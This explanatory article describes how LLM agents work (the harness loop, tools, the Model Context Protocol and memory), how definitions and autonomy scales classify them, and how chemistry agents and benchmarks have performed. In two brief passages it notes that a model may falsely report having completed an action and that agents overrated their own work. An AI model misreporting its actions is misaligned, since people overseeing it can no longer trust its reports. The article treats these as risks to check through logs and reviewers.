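# LLM agents with tools and memory: what they are, where they have been tried in chemistry, healthcare and daily life, and how their risks differ from a plain model's

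## How a language model becomes an agent

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions towards a goal, one at a time, and receives the result of each before choosing the next. The actions are things software can already do, such as searching the web, running a program, reading a calendar or operating a laboratory instrument. Agents use the same models as the chatbots most people know, often the same versions. Since about 2023, companies and research groups have built agents that write software, plan chemical experiments, review patient records and run errands for individuals.

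Writers disagree about how independent a system must be to count as an agent, but they agree much more about how agents work, which is simple enough to describe in full.

### The plain model and the harness

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then train it further to follow instructions. When someone uses the model, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. A plain model can only generate text this way, so it cannot open a file or check today's date. It also keeps nothing from one request to the next, because its knowledge is stored in numbers called weights, which do not change while people use it. A chatbot seems to remember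 the start of a conversation only because its software sends the whole conversation to the model again with each new message.

In an agent, that surrounding program does more, and developers call it the harness. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and has the model generate either tool calls or replies. A tool is any software or device that the model can operate by writing a structured request, known as a tool call. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt, with each tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. Developers train current models to write a tool call in the right format when a tool would help.

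The model's request is only text, and nothing happens until the harness reads it and carries it out. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the model as reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their outputs and manages permissions. A request to delete a folder therefore has no effect if the harness has no delete tool, and if the harness requires a person to approve deletions, the folder stays until someone does.

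### The loop, step by step

One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. A person states a goal. The harness puts it into a prompt together with standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and any saved notes that seem relevant.
2. The model takes in the prompt and produces an output, which is either a tool call or a message to the person.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness checks it against its rules, asks the person for approval where the rules require that, and runs it.
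4. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt. The result may be data, a confirmation or an error message.
5. The model takes in the longer prompt and produces its next output, and the process repeats from step 2 until something stops it.

An agent's loop usually ends when the model produces an output with no tool call in it, which the harness treats as the end. Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*, notes that a turn ends only when the model produces a closing message to the user, such as a report that it has updated the tests. ByteByteGo instead assigns that decision to the harness. Both descriptions fit, since the model and the harness each play a part. A model that wrongly judges its work complete will stop too early, and one that never judges it complete could go on until the money runs out. Developers therefore add limits that do not depend on the model's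 judgment. In a December 2024 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted with approval, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommended stopping conditions such as a maximum number of iterations, and pauses for human feedback at checkpoints or when the agent is stuck.

According to the same passage, the agent needs results from its environment at each step as "ground truth" to assess its progress. In ByteByteGo's example, an agent asked to fix a bug in a program's login module might read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a formatting error and run them once more. A plain model could write the same edit on its first attempt, but it couldn't tell whether the edit had broken something else.

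### Planning and tools

Descriptions of agents usually list four parts: a model, planning, tools and memory. Planning is often text the model generates before or between tool calls to lay out its next steps, rather than a separate piece of software.

Some systems write the whole plan before acting. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* (Li, Wu and Tan, 2025) describes a phone assistant asked to book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing for the day after tomorrow. The model breaks the request into seven sub-tasks: work out the date, check the weather, look up flights, look up trains, compare the prices, read the user's schedule and recommend a journey. Phone apps and online services handle the lookups, a small program compares the prices, and the model combines the results with the user's stored preferences. GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about 25 seconds to produce the plan. Li and colleagues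 found that about 30% of requests to such assistants resemble earlier ones, so their system saves old plans and reuses them with the new date and cities.

An agent that fixes its plan in advance cannot deviate when something unexpected turns up, and its early errors accumulate, as Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Large Language Model Agent*. An agent can instead generate only the next sub-task, look at the result, and then choose again. Other methods branch, so that the agent can explore several possible paths and back out of a bad one.

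Developers used to build much of this into the harness. *LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of more than two hundred works, finds that the support structures are moving into the models, as trained reasoning replaces elaborate prompting. For example, earlier Claude models needed a complex harness to play Pokémon, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the Fable 5 model finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, without maps or navigation aids.

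Each tool has its own way of accepting requests, so for a while developers wrote a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with a service. Ten applications and twenty services could need two hundred connectors. To avoid this, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The protocol is an open standard for the messages that pass between a harness and a tool. Whoever runs a service, such as a calendar, writes one small program called a server. When a harness connects, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of the inputs. The harness passes those descriptions to the model. When the model writes a tool call, the harness forwards it to the server and places the reply in the prompt. Each application and each service now needs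 only one connector, which reduces the two hundred to thirty. The protocol standardizes only the connection, and doesn't ensure that a call is a good idea or that the server's description of a tool is true.

### The context window and lasting memory

Everything a model can take into account at one time has to fit in its context window, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* defines as the maximum number of tokens for a single call to the model, counting both input and output. Windows have become large; Claude Fable 5 takes in up to a million tokens and writes up to 128,000, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Agents can fill even a window of that size, because a single turn may include hundreds of tool calls and, as OpenAI explains, earlier messages and tool calls go back into the prompt when the conversation continues.

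The repetition is also expensive. If each of *n* steps adds *t* tokens and the harness sends the full history every time, the model processes *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens. A hundred steps of 2,000 tokens each leave a history of 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 10.1 million. At $8 per million input tokens, the price listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* for the company's most capable generally available model, that would cost about $81. Providers reduce this cost by caching the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt and charging much less to reuse it, $0.20 per million tokens for the same model. The hundred steps then cost less than $4, excluding output and any fee for writing to the cache. A harness therefore needs to arrange the prompt so that its beginning stays the same. InfoQ reports that OpenAI learned some of its strategies for this from users' bug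 reports.

When the context window runs out of space, the harness has to summarize the history or drop parts of it. Luo and colleagues call the window's contents short-term memory and note that intermediate reasoning often disappears when a task ends.

Lasting memory is information that the system stores outside the model and brings back in later sessions. It can be as simple as a text file of notes. Luo and colleagues describe more elaborate examples. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saves the skills it learns in a library for later use, and Reflexion draws on a record of its earlier trials. They also count retrieval as a kind of memory, in which the system searches documents that other people wrote and adds relevant passages to the prompt.

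All of these reach the model through its context window. The model's weights don't change, so a stored note has an effect only after the harness or a tool call copies it into that window. Either can copy in a wrong note as easily as a right one. How much the notes help depends on the model. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire with persistent files for notes, the files improved the performance of Claude Fable 5 three times more than that of Opus 4.8, an earlier model.

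### An example: moving a dentist appointment

Suppose a person types "Move my dentist appointment to next week" on Monday, December 7. The agent has tools for the person's calendar and the clinic's online booking system. Its lasting memory holds a note from an earlier session that this person prefers appointments after 3 p.m. The harness puts the request, today's date, the note and the tool descriptions into the prompt and calls the model. The tools and the clinic are invented, but the sequence is typical.

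| Step | Tool call written by the model | Result returned by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_event("dentist") | Thursday, December 10, 10:00 a.m., Elm Street Dental, booking 4471 |
| 2 | free_slots("Elm Street Dental", December 14–18, after 3 p.m.) | Tuesday 3:30 p.m.; Thursday 4:00 p.m. |
| 3 | read_calendar(December 14–18) | Team meeting Tuesday 3:00–4:30 p.m.; no other events |
| 4 | move_booking(4471, Thursday 4:00 p.m.) | Error: this slot is no longer available |
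| 5 | free_slots("Elm Street Dental", December 14–18, after 3 p.m.) | Tuesday 3:30 p.m.; Wednesday 3:15 p.m. |
| 6 | move_booking(4471, Wednesday 3:15 p.m.) | Confirmed |
| 7 | move_event("dentist", December 16, 3:15 p.m.) | Calendar updated |

After step 7, the model writes a message with no tool call, telling the person that the appointment is now on Wednesday, December 16, at 3:15 p.m. The harness shows the message and the loop ends.

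Steps 4 to 6 show why the loop is useful. Someone else had taken the Thursday slot in the meantime, so the booking system returned an error, and the model then output a new search. It did not need to read the calendar again because the result of step 3 was still in the context window. Steps 4 and 6 can do more damage than steps 1, 2, 3 and 5, because they try to change a booking at someone else's business while the others only read information. A cautious developer might therefore set the harness to ask for approval before those two steps and let the rest run.

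A plain model given the same request would not have the date of the appointment, the name of the clinic or the person's calendar. It could ask for them, or write an email for the person to send to the clinic. If the person pasted in the calendar and the list of free slots, it could pick Thursday at 4:00 just as well as the agent did, since the reasoning is the same. The person would then have to go to the clinic's website, find the slot gone and type that back to the model, which is work the harness does for an agent. A plain model might also reply that it had moved the appointment when it had not. An agent can make the same false statement, but its harness can keep a log of tool calls to check it against.

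Current systems routinely handle errands of this size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling out online forms and organizing a calendar among the tedious tasks the company's model can take over.

### Where the design came from

Much of the pattern for LLM agents came from two papers. In ReAct, published in October 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google gave a language model a few worked examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions and their results. When answering questions, the model could only search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. The method was also tested in two simulated environments, with only one or two examples in the prompt. It beat systems trained specially for the tasks by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 on a shopping site.

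Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published in February 2023, moved the skill of using tools from the prompt into the model's weights. The researchers had a model insert possible calls to tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, into ordinary text. They ran the calls and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Then they trained the model on the text with those calls included, so that it learned when a call was worth making. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) lists both systems among those that showed models operating in decision loops. Toolformer only partly fits that description, because it could not feed the output of one tool into another.

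Later in 2023, a widely read blog post by Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, helped popularize a formula that Li and colleagues give as "Agent = LLM + Memory + Planning + Tool Use". The formula is a handy checklist, but it leaves out the harness, including the permissions and the stopping rule. Anyone judging a particular system will want to ask about those as well.

### How capable agents are now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 complete paid projects. Most came from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, and the projects span 23 of its work categories, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the finished work a human professional delivered. An agent receives the brief and the input files and must produce the finished work. The median project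 took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's. The main measure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects in which they judge that the agent did the job at least as well as the professional and that a reasonable client would accept the result. A project that is nearly right doesn't count. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six of 240 projects.

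Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. One project was to make a 3D model and realistic images of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but still not of professional quality. In another project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was malformed. Evaluators have to open the 3D file to notice this, which is one reason people still do the judging. When the Center tried an automated judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%.

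The score has since more than doubled again. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and reports an automation rate of 41.3% for it. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are at about 21%.

Some of the rise in scores since 2025 is due to the harness. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, which the model operated through screenshots, clicks and typing. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision, because the working agents tended to overrate their own output. The Center found that this improved the results. A score on the index therefore measures a model together with its harness, and the same model would probably do worse in a poorer one.

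Surprisingly, the agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the professionals longer. Current models finish some jobs, such as coding or digital art, in minutes when a person would need hours, but fail at others that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. The index leaves out projects that require dealing with other people, so it is a poor guide to how an agent would do with a patient or a shopkeeper. Results on other office work are worse. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its own employees.

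## Deciding whether a system is an agent and how autonomous it is

Nearly everyone would call the system that moved the dentist appointment an agent. People disagree about systems with only some of its features, such as a chatbot that can look things up, or a program that calls a language model at fixed points in a routine. Willison complains that people who talk about "agents" tend to assume everyone else shares their definition. Readers of a vendor's brochure or a trial report therefore have to find out what the word means there.

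### The main definitions

The classical definition of an agent comes from Wooldridge's 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. He concedes that no definition is universally accepted and that researchers agree on little except that autonomy is central. He defines an agent as a computer system in some environment that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives, where "autonomously" means without intervention from people or other systems. Teaching slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), also titled *Intelligent Agents*, replace "design objectives" with "delegated objectives". The newer wording suits current systems better, since the person who gives an agent a job is seldom the one who built it.

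The classical definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, Wooldridge's own example, which senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off. He reserves the term "intelligent agent" for systems that also respond promptly to changes, take the initiative towards a goal, and interact with other agents or people. He contrasts agents with MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on blood infections. MYCIN got its facts from a user and gave its advice to that user, so it never acted on anything itself.

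Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the order of the work. In a workflow, code written in advance determines which model calls and tools run and when, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that has a model write marketing copy, checks the result and then has the model translate it is a workflow. So is a program that sorts customers' messages into refund requests, technical problems and general questions, and sends each kind to its own prompt. In both cases, the programmer has laid out every path. Anthropic calls both workflows and agents "agentic systems".

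OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* applies a similar test. An application is an agent only if a language model controls how the work proceeds, which includes recognizing when the work is complete and handing control back to the user after a failure. The model must also choose its tools as it goes, within set limits. Simple chatbots and programs that only label a text as positive or negative fail this test.

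OpenAI and Anthropic use the word "workflow" differently. OpenAI uses it for any sequence of steps towards a goal, so an agent manages a workflow, whereas Anthropic contrasts workflows with agents. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) even classes ReAct, the loop that most LLM agents are built on, as a workflow.

OpenAI also gives a looser definition in *Building agents*, a tutorial for beginners. It describes an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and access to tools, so that it can act on the user's behalf. This definition doesn't specify who chooses the steps.

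Surveys often define agents by their parts instead. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists a profile (the agent's role), memory, planning and action, and adds communication, perception and learning. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, requires an autonomous AI agent to keep its state between interactions, plan several steps ahead, use outside tools, and be able to act without a person approving each step.

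A list of parts is easy to check against a product's documentation, but it is less useful for working out how the product behaves. A system can have a memory, a planner and a dozen tools and still run them in an order that a programmer set in advance.

### Where the definitions disagree

Much of the disagreement about memory comes from using one word for two things. An agent usually needs a record of the task in hand. Without one, the dentist agent could have gone on requesting the Thursday slot that had already gone. *GraphFlow* (2026) writes this into its definition. At step *t* the agent's action is

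*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

where *o*ₜ is what the agent observes, *m*ₜ is its memory so far, and π is the rule by which it chooses. After acting, the agent updates its memory and goes round again. In an LLM agent the context window can serve as *m*ₜ, so the formula doesn't require notes that outlast the task. The classical definition requires even less. Wooldridge calls the thermostat a "purely reactive" agent, because it chooses from the current reading alone.

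Li, Shu and colleagues require an agent to keep something after the task ends. Ardic (2026) disagrees in *Clinical AI agents*, a review in *Frontiers in Digital Health*, which describes clinical agents as planning towards a goal, using tools and adapting their actions to intermediate results. Memory may support these functions but isn't essential in every implementation. This seems the better position. An agent might investigate one patient's records, deciding after each result what to look up next, and then delete everything for privacy. It would still have chosen every step. If the definition required lasting memory, deleting its notes would mean it was no longer an agent, though it would go about the next patient's records in much the same way. Lasting memory does bring its own risks, so a reviewer should ask about it separately.

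Definitions differ in substance on whether a fixed sequence of model calls counts as an agent. Anthropic says it does not. Under the classical definition it can, since even a thermostat, which follows a fixed rule, counts. Some systems fall in between, including some that Anthropic lists as workflows. In one, a central model divides a task into parts and delegates them to other model calls. The code fixes the general pattern, but the model comes up with the subtasks. In another, one model call drafts a literary translation, a second criticizes it, and the two repeat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from workflows by a loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. The translation system would arguably pass that test, but it fails Anthropic's.

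GraphFlow works first as an agent and then as a workflow. The model finds or drafts a diagram of a procedure, edits it, fills in its inputs and launches it. Ordinary software then follows the diagram, and the model affects what happens next only if the diagram includes a step that calls it. One advantage is that anyone responsible for the result can inspect the whole procedure before it runs.

The definitions also differ on supervision. Li, Shu and colleagues define an autonomous agent partly by its freedom from step-by-step approval. If a clinic then required a nurse to confirm every action, its system would no longer qualify, although the model and tools would be the same. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard for clinical deployment, not as an intrinsic capability. That is more practical, because an administrator can turn off an approval step in a minute, and a reviewer who had passed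 the system as "not an agent" because of the nurse would then be wrong. Ardic's distinction also affects how to read trial results. If a doctor corrects a system's mistakes before they reach the patient, the good outcomes are due to both the doctor and the system.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests sort systems into agents and non-agents, but many researchers treat autonomy as a matter of degree. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which compares 21 scholarly works, cites the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on its own perception and learning. Autonomy can also mean independence from a supervisor. A thermostat has a lot of this second kind, since it can run for years without anyone's approval, but almost none of the first, because its designer supplied every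 rule it follows. Bădică and colleagues also find the classical term hard to apply to LLM agents, because these depend on prompts and their behavior is hard to predict. The scales that follow are mainly about supervision.

### A scale for laboratories

Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, review the use of language models in making carbon-based molecules. They set out five levels so that nobody would take every laboratory with a chat window for an autonomous one:

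- **L1, advisory.** The system proposes information or procedures. A person selects and carries out every action.
- **L2, tool-augmented computational.** The system can call software, databases or code, but it cannot operate anything physical.
- **L3, supervised physical execution.** Procedures that the machine generated control the equipment. A person authorizes key steps or resolves exceptions.
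- **L4, closed-loop bounded autonomy.** The system selects experiments, runs them and uses automated measurements as feedback, all within a safe domain that people defined beforehand.
- **L5, extended autonomous research.** The system can rework its plans, recover from failures and pursue goals with several stages. People intervene very little, but explicit controls on safety, resources and access still apply.

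Kumar and colleagues say that a plan generated by a language model does not by itself put a system at the highest level. A plain model can write a six-month research program, including what to do if the first route fails, but the system is still at L1 if a chemist has to carry it all out. They want autonomy demonstrated through the authority to act, feedback, recovery and constraints. A plan is poor evidence of these because it leaves out much of what can go wrong in a laboratory, such as the misplaced tubes, drifting sensors, clogged lines and varying reagents they list. The log of a run in which something went wrong would therefore be better evidence for a claim of L5.

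A system can also reach a high level without a language model making the decisions. In 2020 a mobile robot carried out 688 experiments on photocatalysts (materials that use light to drive a reaction) over eight days. It chose them by Bayesian search, a statistical method for picking promising trials from the results so far, and found mixtures six times more active than the ones it started with. The robot fits the description of L4 but used no LLM. Kumar and colleagues therefore want researchers to report which steps the language model performed and which were done by other software or instruments.

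### A general scale, and why the numbers don't match

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the role left to the user. It illustrates the scale with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and computer the same throughout.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides up a shared plan with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3 the agent does the work and consults the user on direction and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user can only watch the activity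 log and press an emergency off switch. The difference between levels 3 and 4 can be small in practice. A level 3 agent might ask what the finished report should look like, whereas a level 4 agent would choose bullet points and ask the user to approve them.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and from the range of things it can do. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator could run in the background all day without supervision, which would make it highly autonomous even though it can do very little.

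The test they propose for measuring autonomy doesn't fit well with this argument. An evaluator first runs the agent on its own. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator repeats the tasks with increasing help from a user until it reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. A better model in the same harness would need less help, so its level would rise even though nobody had changed the design. The test is useful for finding out how much supervision an agent needs, but the permission settings and logs are a better guide to how much it gets.

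The two scales both run from 1 to 5, but their numbers don't correspond, so calling a product "a level 4 agent" means little unless the seller names the scale. A laboratory where a chemist authorizes the key steps is at L3 on the laboratory scale of Kumar and colleagues, while an agent whose user only approves is at level 4 on the general scale of Feng and colleagues. An agent that analyzes data for a week without supervision could be at level 5 on the general scale but would stay at L2 on the laboratory scale because it moves no equipment. The laboratory scale combines physical reach with supervision, which is reasonable for chemists because a wrong calculation usually matters less to them than a wrong reagent. Li, Shu and colleagues use a third five-level scale, from the think tank Interface, and rate OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as capable of up to level 4.

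Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to ranking systems on any single scale, because a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold wide-ranging credentials. They suggest three separate dimensions. Delegated authority runs from making recommendations, through reversible actions under approval, to changing things directly. Persistence runs from a single response to obligations that recur over many sessions. Environmental coupling runs from a resettable simulation to shared social and physical settings where effects are hard to undo. They also insist that any result applies to a whole configuration of model, harness, environment and the user or institution that delegates the authority. If any of these changes, the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

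### Four questions for a reviewer

These definitions and scales yield four questions that a reviewer can answer without first deciding what "agent" means.

Logs can help a reviewer find out what picks the system's next step. If two runs of the same task gave different intermediate results, the reviewer can check whether the later steps also differed, and whether the model or a rule in the code chose them.

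OpenAI recommends rating each of the system's tools as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can write data or only read it, whether its actions are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The size of a request is a poor guide to its effects because, as Zhu and Cai point out, even a short request can affect a live bank or hospital system.

A system's autonomy also depends on which actions need approval and who gives it. Approving a general plan in advance is a much weaker control than approving each order before it goes out. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that delegates authority, the operator who monitors or takes over, and the people who live with the consequences, who may have had no part in the delegation or the oversight.

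Zhu and Cai warn against treating the different things that can persist in a system as interchangeable: the text of a conversation, a memory of past episodes, a task that can resume, a learned skill and lasting authority. Authority is the easiest to overlook. For example, a system that has lost its memory may still have access to the same bank account.

Four simplified systems show how the answers and the definitions differ. All four are invented, though Utah has piloted prescription renewal by AI and the company Molecule.one has run laboratory projects with agents.

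The chatbot is a plain model with a chat window. The document-search assistant always searches a hospital's guidelines once, then has the model answer from the results. The prescription-renewal system puts each request through a fixed list of checks, using a model to interpret the patient's answers and records. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. The laboratory agent chooses an experiment, has robots run it, reads the measurements and chooses the next experiment. It uses only materials and conditions that a chemist has approved.

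| | Chatbot | Document-search assistant | Prescription-renewal system | Laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next step? | The user | Code | Code, using the model's interpretations | The model |
| What can it change? | Nothing outside the conversation | Nothing; it only reads | A patient's supply of medicine | Equipment, materials and records |
| Who approves? | The user decides whether to act on an answer | Staff decide whether to act on an answer | Nobody in routine cases; a doctor in the rest | A chemist sets the limits and handles faults |
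| What persists? | Nothing | Nothing | Entries in the patient's record; authority to renew | Earlier results; access to the equipment |
| Agent for Wooldridge? | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Agent for Anthropic? | No | No | No, a workflow | Yes |
| Agent in OpenAI's guide? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent in OpenAI's tutorial? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent for Li, Shu and colleagues? | No | No | No | Yes |

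The definitions agree about the chatbot as described. But many products called chatbots now have web search, saved memories and access to email, and each of these can change the answers in the first column.

Sources disagree more about the document-search assistant. Li, Shu and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems because they neither plan nor act. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* counts answering questions from retrieved documents as a representative task for agents, alongside web search and coding. Wooldridge's chapter supports both views. Its treatment of MYCIN, which only gave advice, counts against calling the assistant an agent, but the chapter also gives a program that searches the internet for its user as an example of an agent. If the developer let the model write its own queries and keep searching until it had enough information, the assistant would count as an agent under Anthropic's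 definition and OpenAI's guide, though it still couldn't change anything.

The prescription-renewal system is the reverse case. Three of the five definitions exclude it because it follows an order that a programmer fixed, yet it is the only one of the four systems that can change what a patient takes without anyone approving the individual decision. If a hospital used Anthropic's definition in its rules for agents, those rules would not cover this system. The fixed order lets testers try every path through the checks, but a mistake in one check will recur with every patient it affects. The scale of Feng and colleagues doesn't fit well here either. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the patient, but only the doctor has the power to approve a medical decision.

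As described, the laboratory agent is at L4 on Kumar and colleagues' scale. If the chemist had to approve each experiment, it would drop to L3, and Li, Shu and colleagues would no longer count it as an autonomous agent. They would also exclude it if it kept no state, such as results, between sessions. It would still be an agent by Anthropic's definition and the one in OpenAI's guide in every case, because the model still chooses the experiments.

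## Chemistry agents in software and in the laboratory

Chemistry suits LLM agents because chemists already rely on specialized programs that a model can call as tools, such as those that calculate a molecule's energy or propose ways to make it. Some laboratories also have robots that follow written instructions. Chemists can also check an agent's ideas by testing whether a reaction gives the intended product and measuring the yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the most that the starting materials could give.

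Several agents have worked with real chemicals. Identifying what the language model contributed takes some care, because robots, other software and human chemists always did part of the work.

### ChemCrow and Coscientist

Andres Bran, Sam Cox and colleagues released ChemCrow in April 2023. It connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to 18 chemistry tools. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, credit it with pioneering this design. The tools let the model search the literature, look up a compound's price, predict a reaction's product and plan a synthesis. One tool sent instructions over the internet to a robotic laboratory that IBM ran.

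ChemCrow planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts and carried it out through that laboratory. The laboratory's software sometimes rejected a procedure, for example because it called for too little solvent, and the model revised the procedure until it passed. People did more of the work on the project's other physical result, a new light-absorbing molecule. They gave ChemCrow a set of data and a target wavelength of 369 nanometers. The agent trained a small statistical model on the data and suggested a candidate, which chemists then made and measured. It absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometers, 33 nanometers below the target.

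Bran and colleagues also had chemists and GPT-4 compare ChemCrow's answers with those of GPT-4 without tools. The chemists preferred ChemCrow's. As a judge, GPT-4 could not tell clearly wrong answers from sound ones, which is a good reason to distrust chemistry benchmarks graded by a language model.

Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight, Ben Kline and Gabe Gomes described Coscientist in *Nature* in December 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where they built it, its software modules searched for public information about compounds, read the manuals of robotic equipment, wrote code to run experiments and analyzed the data. In one test, the researchers asked several language models for procedures to make common substances such as aspirin, acetaminophen and ibuprofen. GPT-4 with web search was the only one to write an acceptable procedure for ibuprofen, though other models did better on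 some simpler compounds. The researchers graded only the text of these procedures and did not carry them out.

Coscientist's physical experiments used a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between small wells. The researchers asked the agent to run two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, using the chemicals on hand. The agent looked up suitable conditions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. Its first program used a wrong command for the heating module, so the agent consulted the manual and corrected the code. Analysis of the mixtures found the products of both reactions. People had stocked the chemicals and moved the plates between instruments by hand, but they made no decisions about the chemistry during the run. Both reactions were already in textbooks, so the experiment showed that an agent could operate a laboratory but didn't test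 whether one could find new chemistry.

### Testing agents on chemists' software

ChemCrow, Coscientist and most of their successors each had their own tools and tasks, so nobody could compare them. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues published Crucible Bench to give every model the same tools and tasks. Its 1,078 tasks come from 18 published datasets and cover a typical project from start to finish: designing a molecule, planning how to make it, choosing and improving the reaction conditions, computing the molecule's properties, and identifying the reaction's products from measurements.

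The agents get 75 chemistry tools through the Model Context Protocol, including established programs for quantum chemistry and for planning syntheses. Each model runs in a simple ReAct loop, with a limit of 10 to 100 tool calls depending on the task, and works offline so that it cannot look up the answers. The laboratory tasks use a robot simulator or results that chemists had already measured and published, so no one mixes any chemicals.

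The graders are fixed programs that check the chemistry of what the agent submits, since chemistry software can run without an error and still give a wrong result. For example, a calculation set up for the wrong electronic state of a molecule can return a plausible energy. The graders accept a calculated energy only if it is within 1 kilocalorie per mole of a reference value. A predicted yield must be within 10 percentage points of the measured one. A designed molecule must meet every constraint in the task, and if no molecule can, the correct answer is to submit none.

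Most tasks are pass or fail, but the one on improving a reaction has a continuous score. The agent picks a set of conditions, receives the yield that chemists once measured for it, and repeats this until its budget of experiments runs out. (The Coscientist team had tested its agent in the same way.) The score is

(*y* − *r*) / (*m* − *r*)

where *y* is the best yield among the conditions the agent tried, *m* is the best yield available anywhere in the data, and *r* is the best yield that the same number of random picks would find on average. Suppose random picking would reach 60% and the best available yield is 90%. An agent that finds 75% then scores 0.5, and one that does no better than random picking scores 0.

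Liu and colleagues tested 14 models with and without tools. GLM-5.3 did best with tools, with an overall score of 0.545 out of 1, compared with 0.239 on the same tasks without them. The weakest model went from 0.148 to 0.302. Tools roughly doubled both scores, but the better model gained twice as many points. Without tools, all 14 models scored between 0.129 and 0.242, so much of the difference between their scores with tools seems to come from how well they use the software.

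The overall score hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | GLM-5.3 | Best of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Design a molecule that meets given constraints | 0.607 | 0.632 |
| Plan a route from purchasable materials | 0.200 | 0.310 |
| Choose reagents, solvents and temperature | 0.427 | 0.453 |
| Predict a yield | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Improve a yield within a budget of experiments | 0.333 | 0.464 |
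| Turn a written procedure into a structured protocol | 0.702 | 0.715 |
| Calculate an energy | 0.629 | 0.814 |
| Identify a molecule from measurements | 0.573 | 0.587 |

The route-planning scores look worse than they are because an agent can submit up to ten routes but passes only if one of them matches the route in a patent. A different route scores zero even if it would work just as well in the laboratory. Both DeepSeek models lost more credit through such mismatches than through unusable routes. The high scores for writing protocols look better than they are because they come from partial credit for each correct amount, ingredient or condition. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the protocols would work, since one wrong amount can spoil an experiment.

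The results for yield prediction are poor. The best score, 0.260, only equals the score from predicting the same yield for every reaction. It came from GPT-oss-20b, which ranked second to last overall.

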